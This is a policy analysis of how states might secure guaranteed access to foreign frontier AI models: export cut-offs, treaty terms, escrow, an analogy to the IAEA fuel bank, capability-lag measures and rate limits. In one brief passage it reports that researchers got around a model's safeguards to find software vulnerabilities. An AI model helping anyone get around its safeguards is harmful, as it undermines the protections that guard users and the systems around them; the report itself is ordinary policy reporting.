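GPPi offers European governments two readings of the programme. The first is that the administration has no settled plan, and its departments disagree about how far to promote or restrict AI exports. The second is that the programme is a tool of trade policy. Washington could, for instance, make access to restricted technology depend on buying American products at every other layer, or ask for concessions on unrelated matters. GPPi thinks the truth is probably a mixture. The November licensing rule and the dispute over Britain's digital tax fit both readings. A recipient would need protection in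 either case, because confusion in Washington can interrupt its supply just as a deliberate threat can.

The programme does not ask buyers to stop developing AI. In exceptional cases, it even lets a foreign company supply the model in a package for its home market. GPPi gives the example of Mistral, a French developer, which could supply the model for a package sold in France. Washington wants buyers to avoid Chinese technology, and a government could agree to that while building its own frontier model.

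### Using these deals as treaty templates

A treaty could reuse several terms from these agreements. The Qatar deal has a quantity and an end date, and the Technology Prosperity Deal has a notice period. The exports programme requires applicants to explain who will build, own, operate and support each part of the service, and a similar explanation would make a useful annex to a guarantee. A treaty could also include exchanges with national safety institutes, as the company memoranda do, which would help a recipient without a frontier laboratory understand the models it depends on.

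The drafters would have to write the central promise of guaranteed access themselves. None of the five agreements in the table specifies which model a state will get, how many tokens it may use or what the provider owes if service stops. They also don't commit the United States to letting foreign customers keep using American models. The promise to Qatar may be binding, but it covers only chips.

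Leicht, who co-wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's paper, has proposed a structure that would fill part of this gap. A government would negotiate a framework agreement with each major developer. One part would cover the models the government itself uses, and the other would set guarantees and conditions for the developer's contracts with the country's private firms. Leicht thinks the Technology Prosperity Deal may have come closest to the mix of supply arrangements that such agreements should support. He also advises states to build their software so that they can switch between developers' models, which they can do without any supplier's consent.

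The existing deals do not show that companies would refuse stronger terms. Britain and Australia gave up almost nothing when they signed their memoranda, and both kept the right to buy elsewhere and to build their own models, so Anthropic and OpenAI had little reason to promise more. A state that closed a serious AI programme would be offering something valuable, but most of the benefit would go to the company's home state. The recipient of the access would therefore need that home state either to sign the agreement or to pay the company for making the promise.

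## Who can make the promise binding?

A provider can keep a promise to serve a foreign state only while its home state lets it. Supply contracts commonly excuse a seller whose government has banned the sale. Without that excuse, the customer could claim money but would still have no service. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, Microsoft pledged to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. That is about as far as a company can go. A lawsuit might eventually restore the service, but customers would have to manage without it in the meantime.

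### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models for cyber defence.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This applied even to its own foreign employees in the United States. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It says it switched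 both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

Leaders of the G7 countries met in France the following week. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Reuters, 2026) cites diplomats who said delegates had discussed with Lutnick an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence for Mythos. These partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls. Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Glasswing's international members were still waiting for Mythos.

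In exchange, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security problems proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW, and promised American officials earlier access to new models and computing power for their tests. Foreign governments could lobby Lutnick, but they had no agreement to invoke.

The invented state gains $700 million a year from AI, so losing all access for 18 days would cost it about $35 million, not counting disruption. The real episode was milder. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that all its other models would stay available. If the state had fallen back on a model three quarters as useful at the same price, it would have lost about $15 million. Fable was also only three days old, so few customers could have depended on it. But nobody knew on 12 June that the stop would last 18 days. A hospital or tax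 office would have had to start moving to another system at once, and would have paid for the move even though the service came back.

The cut-off did the American government little direct harm, but Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, expects the indirect harm to be large. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the cut-off with Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, which led European customers to look for other suppliers. He counts 46 countries putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects. The loss of trust may make Washington more careful next time, but the risk of losing it did not prevent the June order.

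### Remote use as an export

The order's legal basis affects how easily the United States could issue another like it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

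Both apply only if something is exported. Commerce treated a customer's remote use of Fable as a release of controlled technology, even though the model's weights never left the provider's machines.

Mayer Brown said that position was new in three ways. First, Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce's letter did not identify that item. Second, the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would grant the power that Commerce assumed in the letter. Third, the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Commerce used it to require licences for every foreigner. Another law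 firm, Greenberg Traurig, also described the order as the first known use of its kind in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5*.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order without conceding this, relying instead on a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The lawyers' objections look strong, but a recipient state should not rely on them for its guarantee. Congress could remove the main objection by passing the bill, and a government that expects to lose in court can still interrupt a service for weeks.

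### What became of the trusted partners

The G7 idea could have given allied states a special status, but the term "trusted partner" has since come to refer mainly to companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was dictating which firms could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies the most advanced models before their public release, with unclear rules for joining. The government had not published its framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed several unanswered questions, including whether developers may share models with foreign governments. There is no published procedure for a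 country to become a trusted partner.

Foreign organisations can still hope to join Glasswing. Anthropic had planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and the European Union was seeking access to Mythos in early July, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. But Anthropic grants places in the programme in coordination with the American government, and membership gives an organisation's home state no rights.

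Britain's experience in the autumn shows how easily access can be interrupted. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said this was because "they're American companies" and that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. Its 2025 memorandum with Britain provided for joint research on AI risks but did not entitle the institute to any particular model.

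The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. A country with less influence in Washington might have waited longer. The White House got what it wanted by making a request, which a treaty that restricted only formal export controls would not have covered.

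### Ways to bind the home state

A treaty could oblige the home state not to interrupt the service by law, licence or informal request. Trade treaties usually let a party set its duties aside to protect essential security interests, and the United States would hardly accept a frontier AI treaty without that exception. The recipient could instead try to limit suspensions. The treaty might require the home state to suspend only the model that caused the concern, leave the next-best one running, and satisfy a neutral panel if it wanted to continue the suspension beyond 30 days. If the home state refused to comply, the recipient's own promise not to develop frontier AI would lapse. That would worry the home state much more if the recipient had an idle laboratory than if it had never had one.

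A standing licence exemption would be easier to obtain. Commerce could write into its regulations that users in the recipient state need no licence, but it could also delete that exemption at short notice. Its rule of 19 November 2026 on remote access to chips, which introduced licensing for Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries, took effect the day it was published.

An exemption works only if the provider can tell who is exempt. During the June shutdown it could not, so even a state with a perfect exemption might have lost Fable along with everyone else. A register of verified accounts, agreed in advance, would solve this at little expense, but it would also let the home state cut off the exempt country without inconveniencing its own citizens. The June shutdown also hit American customers, who had good reason to press for a quick end to it.

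Buying from several providers helps only if they answer to different governments. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after a request from the American government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Suppose each of two equally good suppliers has a 10% yearly chance of a year-long stop. If the stops are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%, and the state's expected loss falls from $70 million a year to $7 million, before switching costs. If one government controls both suppliers and always stops them together, the loss stays at $70 million. China is the obvious second home state, but the United States would probably want the recipient to avoid it as part of the deal.

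Another approach is escrow. Software buyers sometimes have a third party hold a program's source code and release it if the vendor fails. For AI, an agent outside the home state would hold the weights and pass them to a licensed operator after, say, seven days without service. Sending the weights abroad is an export, so the home state has to consent at the start, while it still wants something from the recipient. Later it can stop new deposits, but it cannot easily recover weights already deposited.

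Home states will resist escrow because every escrow site would be another target for theft. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, has said AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. The provider would also have to deposit each new version of its model, and the operator would need chips ready to run it.

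Those chips could cover only the state's most valuable uses. In the example, 1% of the state's use, for emergency medicine and the power grid, accounts for $495 million of its $700 million gain. The provider spends about $2 million a year on computing for that 1%, though a small standby cluster would cost more per token. An international body could run such a reserve for many states, which would spread the cost and mean that neither party decides whether to release it.

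The table shows the invented state's loss under each arrangement, assuming that every fallback takes a week to start. It omits the standing exemption because that either prevents the stop or does nothing.

| Protection | Loss in an 18-day stop | Loss in a year-long stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35 million | $700 million |
| Treaty with 180 days' notice, if honoured | Nothing | $355 million |
| Open-weight model, three quarters as useful | $22 million | $308 million |
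| Escrow or international reserve, critical 1% only | $20 million | $215 million |
| Equally good supplier in another home state | $13 million | $13 million |

A small reserve for critical uses does better here than a weaker, open-weight model for everything, because much of the state's gain comes from a few uses. A state with more evenly spread gains would prefer the open-weight model. Either way, the first week accounts for $13 million, so regular rehearsals of the switch could be worth more than an elaborate legal remedy.

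### The nuclear fuel bank

Nuclear power already has an international fuel reserve. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which few countries produce, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Governments therefore wanted to reassure states without enrichment plants that they would not need them. The IAEA's board approved a fuel bank in 2010, and donors pledged about $150 million. Since 2019 the agency has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fill one large reactor.

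To draw on the bank, a state must have lost its supply for a power plant and be unable to replace it on the market, from another government or by other means. It must have a safeguards agreement covering all its peaceful nuclear activities. The agency must also have found no diversion of declared nuclear material there, and its board must not be considering any safeguards issue concerning the state. The state pays the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to replenish the stock. The director general applies these criteria without a board vote on each case.

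An AI reserve could copy much of this. Its trigger would be a fact anyone can check, such as seven days without service and no equivalent model on sale, so nobody would have to prove why the home state acted. The recipient would qualify if inspectors had found no breach of its promise not to develop its own frontier AI. An official would then decide using fixed criteria, and the home state would have no vote.

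Two other nuclear schemes directly address the exporter's licensing power. Russia keeps its own reserve of 120 tonnes at Angarsk and has undertaken to issue the export licences when the IAEA calls for a delivery. Under a British model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 2011, the supplier's government promises not to interrupt an enrichment contract for non-commercial reasons, and no reserve is kept. An AI home state could sign a similar agreement, although, like Russia's undertaking, it would depend on the government keeping its word.

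A state that loses its nuclear fuel supplier has more time to find a replacement than one that loses its AI provider. A reactor typically refuels every 12 to 24 months, so the state can often keep generating electricity while it applies to the bank, whereas a model's users lose the service as soon as the provider cuts them off. A state can also store uranium for decades, but it cannot stockpile AI output, and stored weights fall behind as newer models appear. An AI reserve therefore has to be a working service, with recent weights, powered chips and trained staff. Escrowed weights are useless without chips, and the nuclear bank has a similar gap because it supplies uranium but not finished fuel assemblies, which manufacturers make for particular reactor designs.

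The fuel bank also did not require states to give anything up. Some earlier proposals had reserved assured fuel for countries that renounced enrichment, but many developing countries objected, and the IAEA's board left intact every state's right to produce its own fuel. The United Arab Emirates did make that trade, in a separate agreement with the United States in 2009. Three years later it signed fuel contracts with six companies under several governments, including those of the United States, France and Russia.

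### Import or build

Buyers of frontier AI cannot choose among suppliers' home states in this way. The June cut-off intensified the debate over whether middle powers should secure their imports or create another source.

A plan published by Forethought, a research organisation, favours importing frontier AI and building leverage to protect access to it. Middle powers would host data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in the leading companies, and use so much American AI that cutting them off would be expensive. Countries in the chip supply chain would also be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States withheld its models. Later, allies might demand kill switches on American data centres. The plan does not recommend that middle powers develop their own frontier models, because catching up looks too hard.

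Hosting data centres and investing give a state influence over the company, but the company was not the obstacle in June. Forethought argues that foreign data centres would give the company more leverage against its own government. They may, but the June order covered foreign users everywhere, so a data centre on the recipient's soil would not by itself have kept Fable running. Chip supply does put pressure on the home state, but only a few countries, such as Taiwan and South Korea, can withhold chips, and the invented state probably can't. Forethought also concedes that threatening to turn to China is far outside what politicians would now consider.

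Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommended framework agreements with each major developer. On 19 June 2026, a week after the cut-off, he discussed the alternative, a joint allied model, with the podcast host Tom Reed. He still prefers a division of labour in which the United States builds the models and its allies supply components, manufacturing and data centres. He sees a joint model as a hedge in case that fails, and doubts that it will happen. The episode's introduction overstates his position by presenting him as wanting middle powers to band together and build frontier models.

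He made the cost estimate shortly before the interview, and he cites the Fable incident as a reason to fear American volatility. But he gives no date or event that turned him from importing to building, and he seems instead to have added building as a fallback. He estimates that the project would take $500 billion over four years and about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and that every six months of delay would add some $100 billion. Because the project would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents, the US government can obstruct the attempt to replace a finished model as well as cut off access to it.

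*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo to which Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative contributed, argues that states become dependent if they import closed models and weak if they limit their use of AI, and that a multinational partnership is the only affordable way to avoid both. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Computing power would be harder to secure than talent. In October 2025 the G7 without the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States, though the EU planned five sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027.

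The memo projects that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht's total is about 24 times the cost of that cluster. Much of the gap arises because the memo prices a single cluster, while Leicht prices four years of keeping up with the leaders. Abecassis and colleagues also hope that clever research choices will reduce the need for scale, but they acknowledge that the partners would probably have to invest significantly more to keep pace. Leicht's figure seems safer for planning a project meant to match the best American models.

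The countries Leicht has in mind (Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea) have roughly 760 million people. If his estimate is divided by population, the share for a state of 10 million is about $1.6 billion a year, more than twice what the invented state gains from AI. The state would do better as a customer than as a full partner unless the project earned large revenues or the state valued security very highly. Either role could conflict with a promise not to help others develop frontier AI, so the state would need an exception for the allied project before signing.

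## How far behind the frontier may the supplied model be?

A home state could keep every promise not to interrupt service and still leave the recipient with a year-old model. An access guarantee therefore has to limit the capability lag, which is the gap in time or ability between the best existing model and the best one the recipient may use. "Best existing model" could mean the best one a laboratory uses internally, offers to selected customers, or sells to the general public, and in 2026 these were often different models.

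### Where to start counting

Measuring the lag from the internal model would promise the recipient the most, but outsiders can hardly check when a laboratory began using that model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got an unusually close look in autumn 2026, when Anthropic let it study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. A foreign government's inspectors would probably see less. The laboratory could also describe any internal model as an unfinished experiment, sometimes truthfully.

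Anyone can see when a model goes on general sale, but a provider can avoid a promise tied to that date by not selling the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced on 30 November that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. A state entitled to whatever Anthropic sells to the public would get no new frontier models during the pause, without Anthropic breaking its promise. Releasing a model only to selected users has the same effect. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was available only to selected users in October, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on its index in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*.

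The lag is better measured from the day anyone outside the company first uses the model for their own work. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, and the White House then blocked a plan to extend access to 120. Fable 5 did not go on general sale until June. Between those two releases, a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and that nobody should assume it would always get frontier models early.

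A provider could try to evade this definition by calling its early users "testers" or "partners". The text should cover all outside use except safety testing, and require the provider to notify the recipient on the day such use begins. It should also specify which version must be supplied, since a state promised "the model" in June could have received either Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5.

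### Days, generations or test scores

The simplest clause limits the delay to a fixed number of days. If Google had promised to supply each model within 90 days of its first outside use, the recipient would have been entitled to Gemini 4 Carbon by 26 January 2027, whether or not it was on general sale.

Such a clause needs a safety exception. Anthropic paused releases because it thought its filters were too weak, and forcing it to supply a paused model would spread the danger the pause was meant to contain. A fair exception would let the provider withhold a model from the recipient only while also withholding it from comparable customers at home.

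*Sharing the AI Windfall* measures the lag in generations instead, and suggests that an American developer could share models one to three generations behind its best. But "generation" has no fixed meaning. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 to its public list of measurements. Three generations before GPT-5.4 could mean GPT-5.1, which was a few months old, or GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The provider chooses the version numbers, so it could lengthen the lag by numbering fewer of its releases. A model several versions old might also be close to retirement. The essay makes one good point in favour of older models, which is that they could still be better than anything consumers can buy if frontier development becomes secretive.

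The third option is a maximum gap in test scores. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a permitted gap of seven points would equal six months of progress.

Points and months do not convert so neatly in practice, because progress comes in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. A state using GLM-5.2 could say it was 3.4 months behind or nine points behind, and nine points sounds much worse.

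The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. A provider that wanted an old model to look nearly new could also favour tests that most models now pass. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, which leaves little room to distinguish newer models. A neutral body would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly.

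A treaty could limit the delay in supplying models as its main rule and limit the gap in scores as a backstop. The recipient would get each model within 90 days. If its best available model fell more than an agreed number of points behind the best model in outside use, the provider would have to close the gap sooner.

### What a lag costs in ability

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled professionals to do it. They then fit a curve relating a task's length to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually works several times faster than the human.

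If the time horizon doubles every D months, a recipient held L months behind can use models only for tasks that are shorter by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If the supplied model lags the frontier by six months and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the best model can handle tasks 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as long as the recipient's can. If the best model could complete 16-hour tasks half the time, the recipient's model would complete tasks of about 5 hours 40 minutes at the same rate.

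The doubling time for AI time horizons has shortened. METR's original data, released in March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on the earlier plot at four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

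The pace could be faster still inside the leading companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate concerns a capabilities index rather than task length, so the last column below only illustrates what a similar acceleration would do.

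| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |

A lag fixed in months therefore leaves the recipient further behind in capability if progress accelerates. That is the best argument for the score backstop, which would shorten the lag automatically.

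The ratio between the frontier model's time horizon and the supplied model's is more reliable than either horizon in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every assumption it tested about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those human times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in a four-month doubling time would put the ratio for a six-month lag between 2.6 and 3.2.

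Even a reliable ratio does not translate directly into usefulness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differ, and models do worse on messier work. In METR's November tests, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

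In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, D is longer for everyday work than for METR's tasks, and a recipient could accept a longer lag than the table suggests.

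### The longest lag worth accepting

A state that can download an open-weight model does not need a guarantee to get that model's level of ability. Several groups have measured how far such models trail the closed frontier. Epoch AI tracks the gap in general ability, and its *Open-weight models* lists results for particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, and ORF Middle East reports one by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) relies on an estimate by Emberson for the gap between countries.

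| Models compared with the closed or US frontier | Ability | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, August 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| Open-weight, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4, released April 2026 | General | About 8 months | ORF Middle East |
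| Chinese models, 2026 | General | About 7 months | Finke |

The open-weight and Chinese gaps overlap because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. These include DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. Epoch earlier estimated the general open-weight gap at three months, so that gap has not been closing steadily.

If the open-weight gap is G months, a guarantee with a lag of L months gives the recipient a head start of G − L months over what it could download. It can then complete tasks 2^((G−L)/D) times as long, where D is the doubling time of task length in months. With a three-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the state can do tasks about 1.2 times as long in general work, where the open-weight gap is four months, and twice as long in cyber work, where the gap is seven months. At a lag of four months,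 the advantage in general work disappears, though some advantage in cyber remains.

This limit moves with the gap between open-weight models and the frontier. Leicht doubts that open-weight models will reliably provide frontier abilities, because American developers find it hard to make money from giving away their best work and Chinese developers might stop releasing theirs once other countries depend on them. If he is right, the gap will widen and a model six months behind the frontier could become worth having. The home state may also require the recipient to avoid Chinese models, which would leave the recipient with a weaker fallback and make it easier for the provider to offer old models. A recipient that agrees to such a ban should get a shorter lag in return. It could also ask for a guarantee that the supplied model will always be at least as good as the best open-weight one.

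Cheaper open-weight models reduce how far behind the frontier the supplied model may be. ORF Middle East reports that DeepSeek V4 costs about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.7, and argues that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work. In the invented state, an open-weight model three quarters as useful as the best one would yield $400 million a year if both cost $5 per million tokens. At a seventh of that price, it would yield about $829 million, more than the $700 million from the best model at $5. A guarantee at $5 would then not be worth using for the average task, even if the supplied model had no lag.

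### The case for a short lag and the case for waiting

Leicht thinks small differences in AI ability will matter a great deal. He cites the most competitive markets, where high-frequency traders invest enormous sums to save microseconds and AI developers treat even marginal advantages over one another as decisive. He expects the same pressure to spread to whole national industries, and warns that AI-assisted legal challenges, regulatory filings and synthetic media could overwhelm governments with weaker AI.

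His argument about industries is based on unusual markets. A trader who is a microsecond late loses the whole trade, but a clinic that summarises its notes with a three-month-old model loses very little. Lag does the most harm when someone else is using a newer model against the state or its firms. Tax offices face this when they deal with multinationals whose lawyers use the latest models, and so does anyone defending a network.

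A delay gives the provider time to test the model and repair its safeguards, and it gives the home state time to patch the vulnerabilities the model finds before more people can exploit them. A short delay may also benefit the recipient. A state with a 30-day lag would have received Fable 5 on 9 July 2026, after the June cut-off had ended, so it would not have had to move any hospitals off the model.

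The home state also wants to keep its lead. This is a serious concern if the recipient is a rival with an idle laboratory, because the rival could learn from the new model's answers and restart the laboratory. It is a weak reason to withhold models from a country that has never had a laboratory, as long as the provider can stop others from using that country's accounts.

The United States already has a delay of this kind. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to create a voluntary review. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that classified tests identify models with advanced cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers of covered models can give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing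 the models with other trusted partners. The order does not let the government block a release.

Companies may not feel free to refuse. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Fable and Mythos, imposed ten days after the order, were an implicit threat to other developers. The administration reportedly cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by 8 July, twelve days after its restricted preview began, and completed the framework for the reviews in early August.

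A month's delay reduces task length by a factor of only 1.2 at the four-month doubling time, but it can remove most of a guarantee's value. Suppose the review delays every American release by 30 days and nothing delays open-weight models. The general gap of four months then shrinks to about three, so a recipient that waits another 90 days has no head start left over open-weight models. The gap would shrink less if open-weight developers depend on copying the American models' answers. The treaty should therefore count the review towards the lag, measuring it from the day federal evaluators first receive the model. That would also give the recipient a remedy if a "voluntary" review lasted for months.

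### Different lags for different uses

The state has little reason to pay for a short lag on all its usage, because in the example the critical 1% of its tokens are worth $500 per million and the rest about $7. The table assumes that an open-weight model is three quarters as useful as a frontier model for every task and costs a seventh as much.

| Arrangement | State's yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Newest model for everything | $700 million |
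| Open-weight model for everything | $829 million |
| Newest model for the critical 1%, open-weight for the rest | $949 million |

Access to the newest model is worth about $120 million a year more to the state than the open-weight alternative, and all of that value comes from the 1% of tokens that go to critical uses. If open-weight models are six months behind and usefulness falls steadily over that gap, each month of lag on the critical uses costs the state about $21 million a year. Lag on the other uses costs nothing, because the state would use the open-weight model for them anyway.

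A provider should find this easier to accept because it would supply its newest model only to a short list of hospitals, grid operators and security teams that it could vet. Everyone else could wait three months or more. The provider cannot reliably tell from a prompt whether a user is defending a network or attacking one, so the lag would have to depend on the account rather than the request.

The case for supplying the newest model without delay is strongest for cyber defence. Open-weight models trail the frontier there by six or seven months, and attackers may have stolen or misused something newer. Governments acted on fear of such attacks when Mythos appeared in April. Germany's central bank called for European access, and India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the country's central bank and told banks to share information about threats. But the Swiss financial regulator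 warned that making such models broadly available without controls would itself be a systemic risk. Giving a national security team access before the public would address both concerns.

The lag could be longest for work such as designing viruses, where misuse could kill people in many countries. For health care and other specialised fields, *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests sharing narrow models, which are easier to evaluate than general ones. A provider could immediately supply a new narrow model for reading medical scans while holding back the general model.

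## Who is served first when computing power runs short?

A state entitled to the newest model can still have its requests refused if the provider has too few chips to serve everyone. Providers ration access to their models even in ordinary times, and a customer's priority depends largely on what it has bought.

The basic tool is the rate limit, a cap on the requests or tokens a customer may use in a given time. Anthropic sorts customers into tiers by usage history and account standing. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer in the top standard tier may send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4 million new input tokens a minute, receive 800,000 output tokens a minute and spend $200,000 a month. The invented state uses about 190 million tokens a minute on average. With the mix of text assumed earlier, most of those tokens are cached and don't count toward the limits. Even so, a single account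 for the whole state would need 14 times each token limit and over 200 times the spending cap, so the state would have to negotiate its own arrangement.

Anthropic describes these ceilings as "not guaranteed minimums". The company also limits how fast a customer's use can grow, so a health service that tripled its use in the first hours of an epidemic might have requests refused while still below its ceiling. The ceilings also change with the provider's supply of computing power. After a deal for computing power from SpaceX, Anthropic raised its lowest tier's limit for Opus models from 30,000 input tokens a minute to 500,000, according to the software company MindStudio. A provider that loses capacity can lower its ceilings.

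Customers can pay for faster service. OpenAI's *Fast mode* runs up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard service and costs twice as much for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a customer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may move some requests back to standard speed and charge the standard rate. OpenAI gives no speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra.

Reserved capacity gives a customer a stronger claim, because the provider sets computing power aside whether or not others are waiting. Under OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, a company buys a set dollar amount of usage per minute for one model, can use it even at peak demand, and pays the normal rate for anything above it. The invented state would need to reserve about $950 a minute to cover its average use. OpenAI deducts usage at list price, so each reserved dollar would buy fewer tokens if prices rose.

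Reserving enough computing power for the busiest hour is expensive. In OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, which covers older models, 50,000 tokens a minute of GPT-5.5 cost $750 a day, with a 30-day minimum. That comes to about $10 per million input tokens if the customer uses its full allowance around the clock, and $21 if it uses half. OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime, which allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year.

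Anthropic used to sell something similar, with a target of 99.5% uptime, which allows up to 44 hours of failure a year. Anthropic's *Service tiers* now lists it as a legacy product, closed to new buyers and unavailable on recent models such as Opus 5.5. A treaty should therefore describe the service it guarantees rather than name a product that the provider can withdraw.

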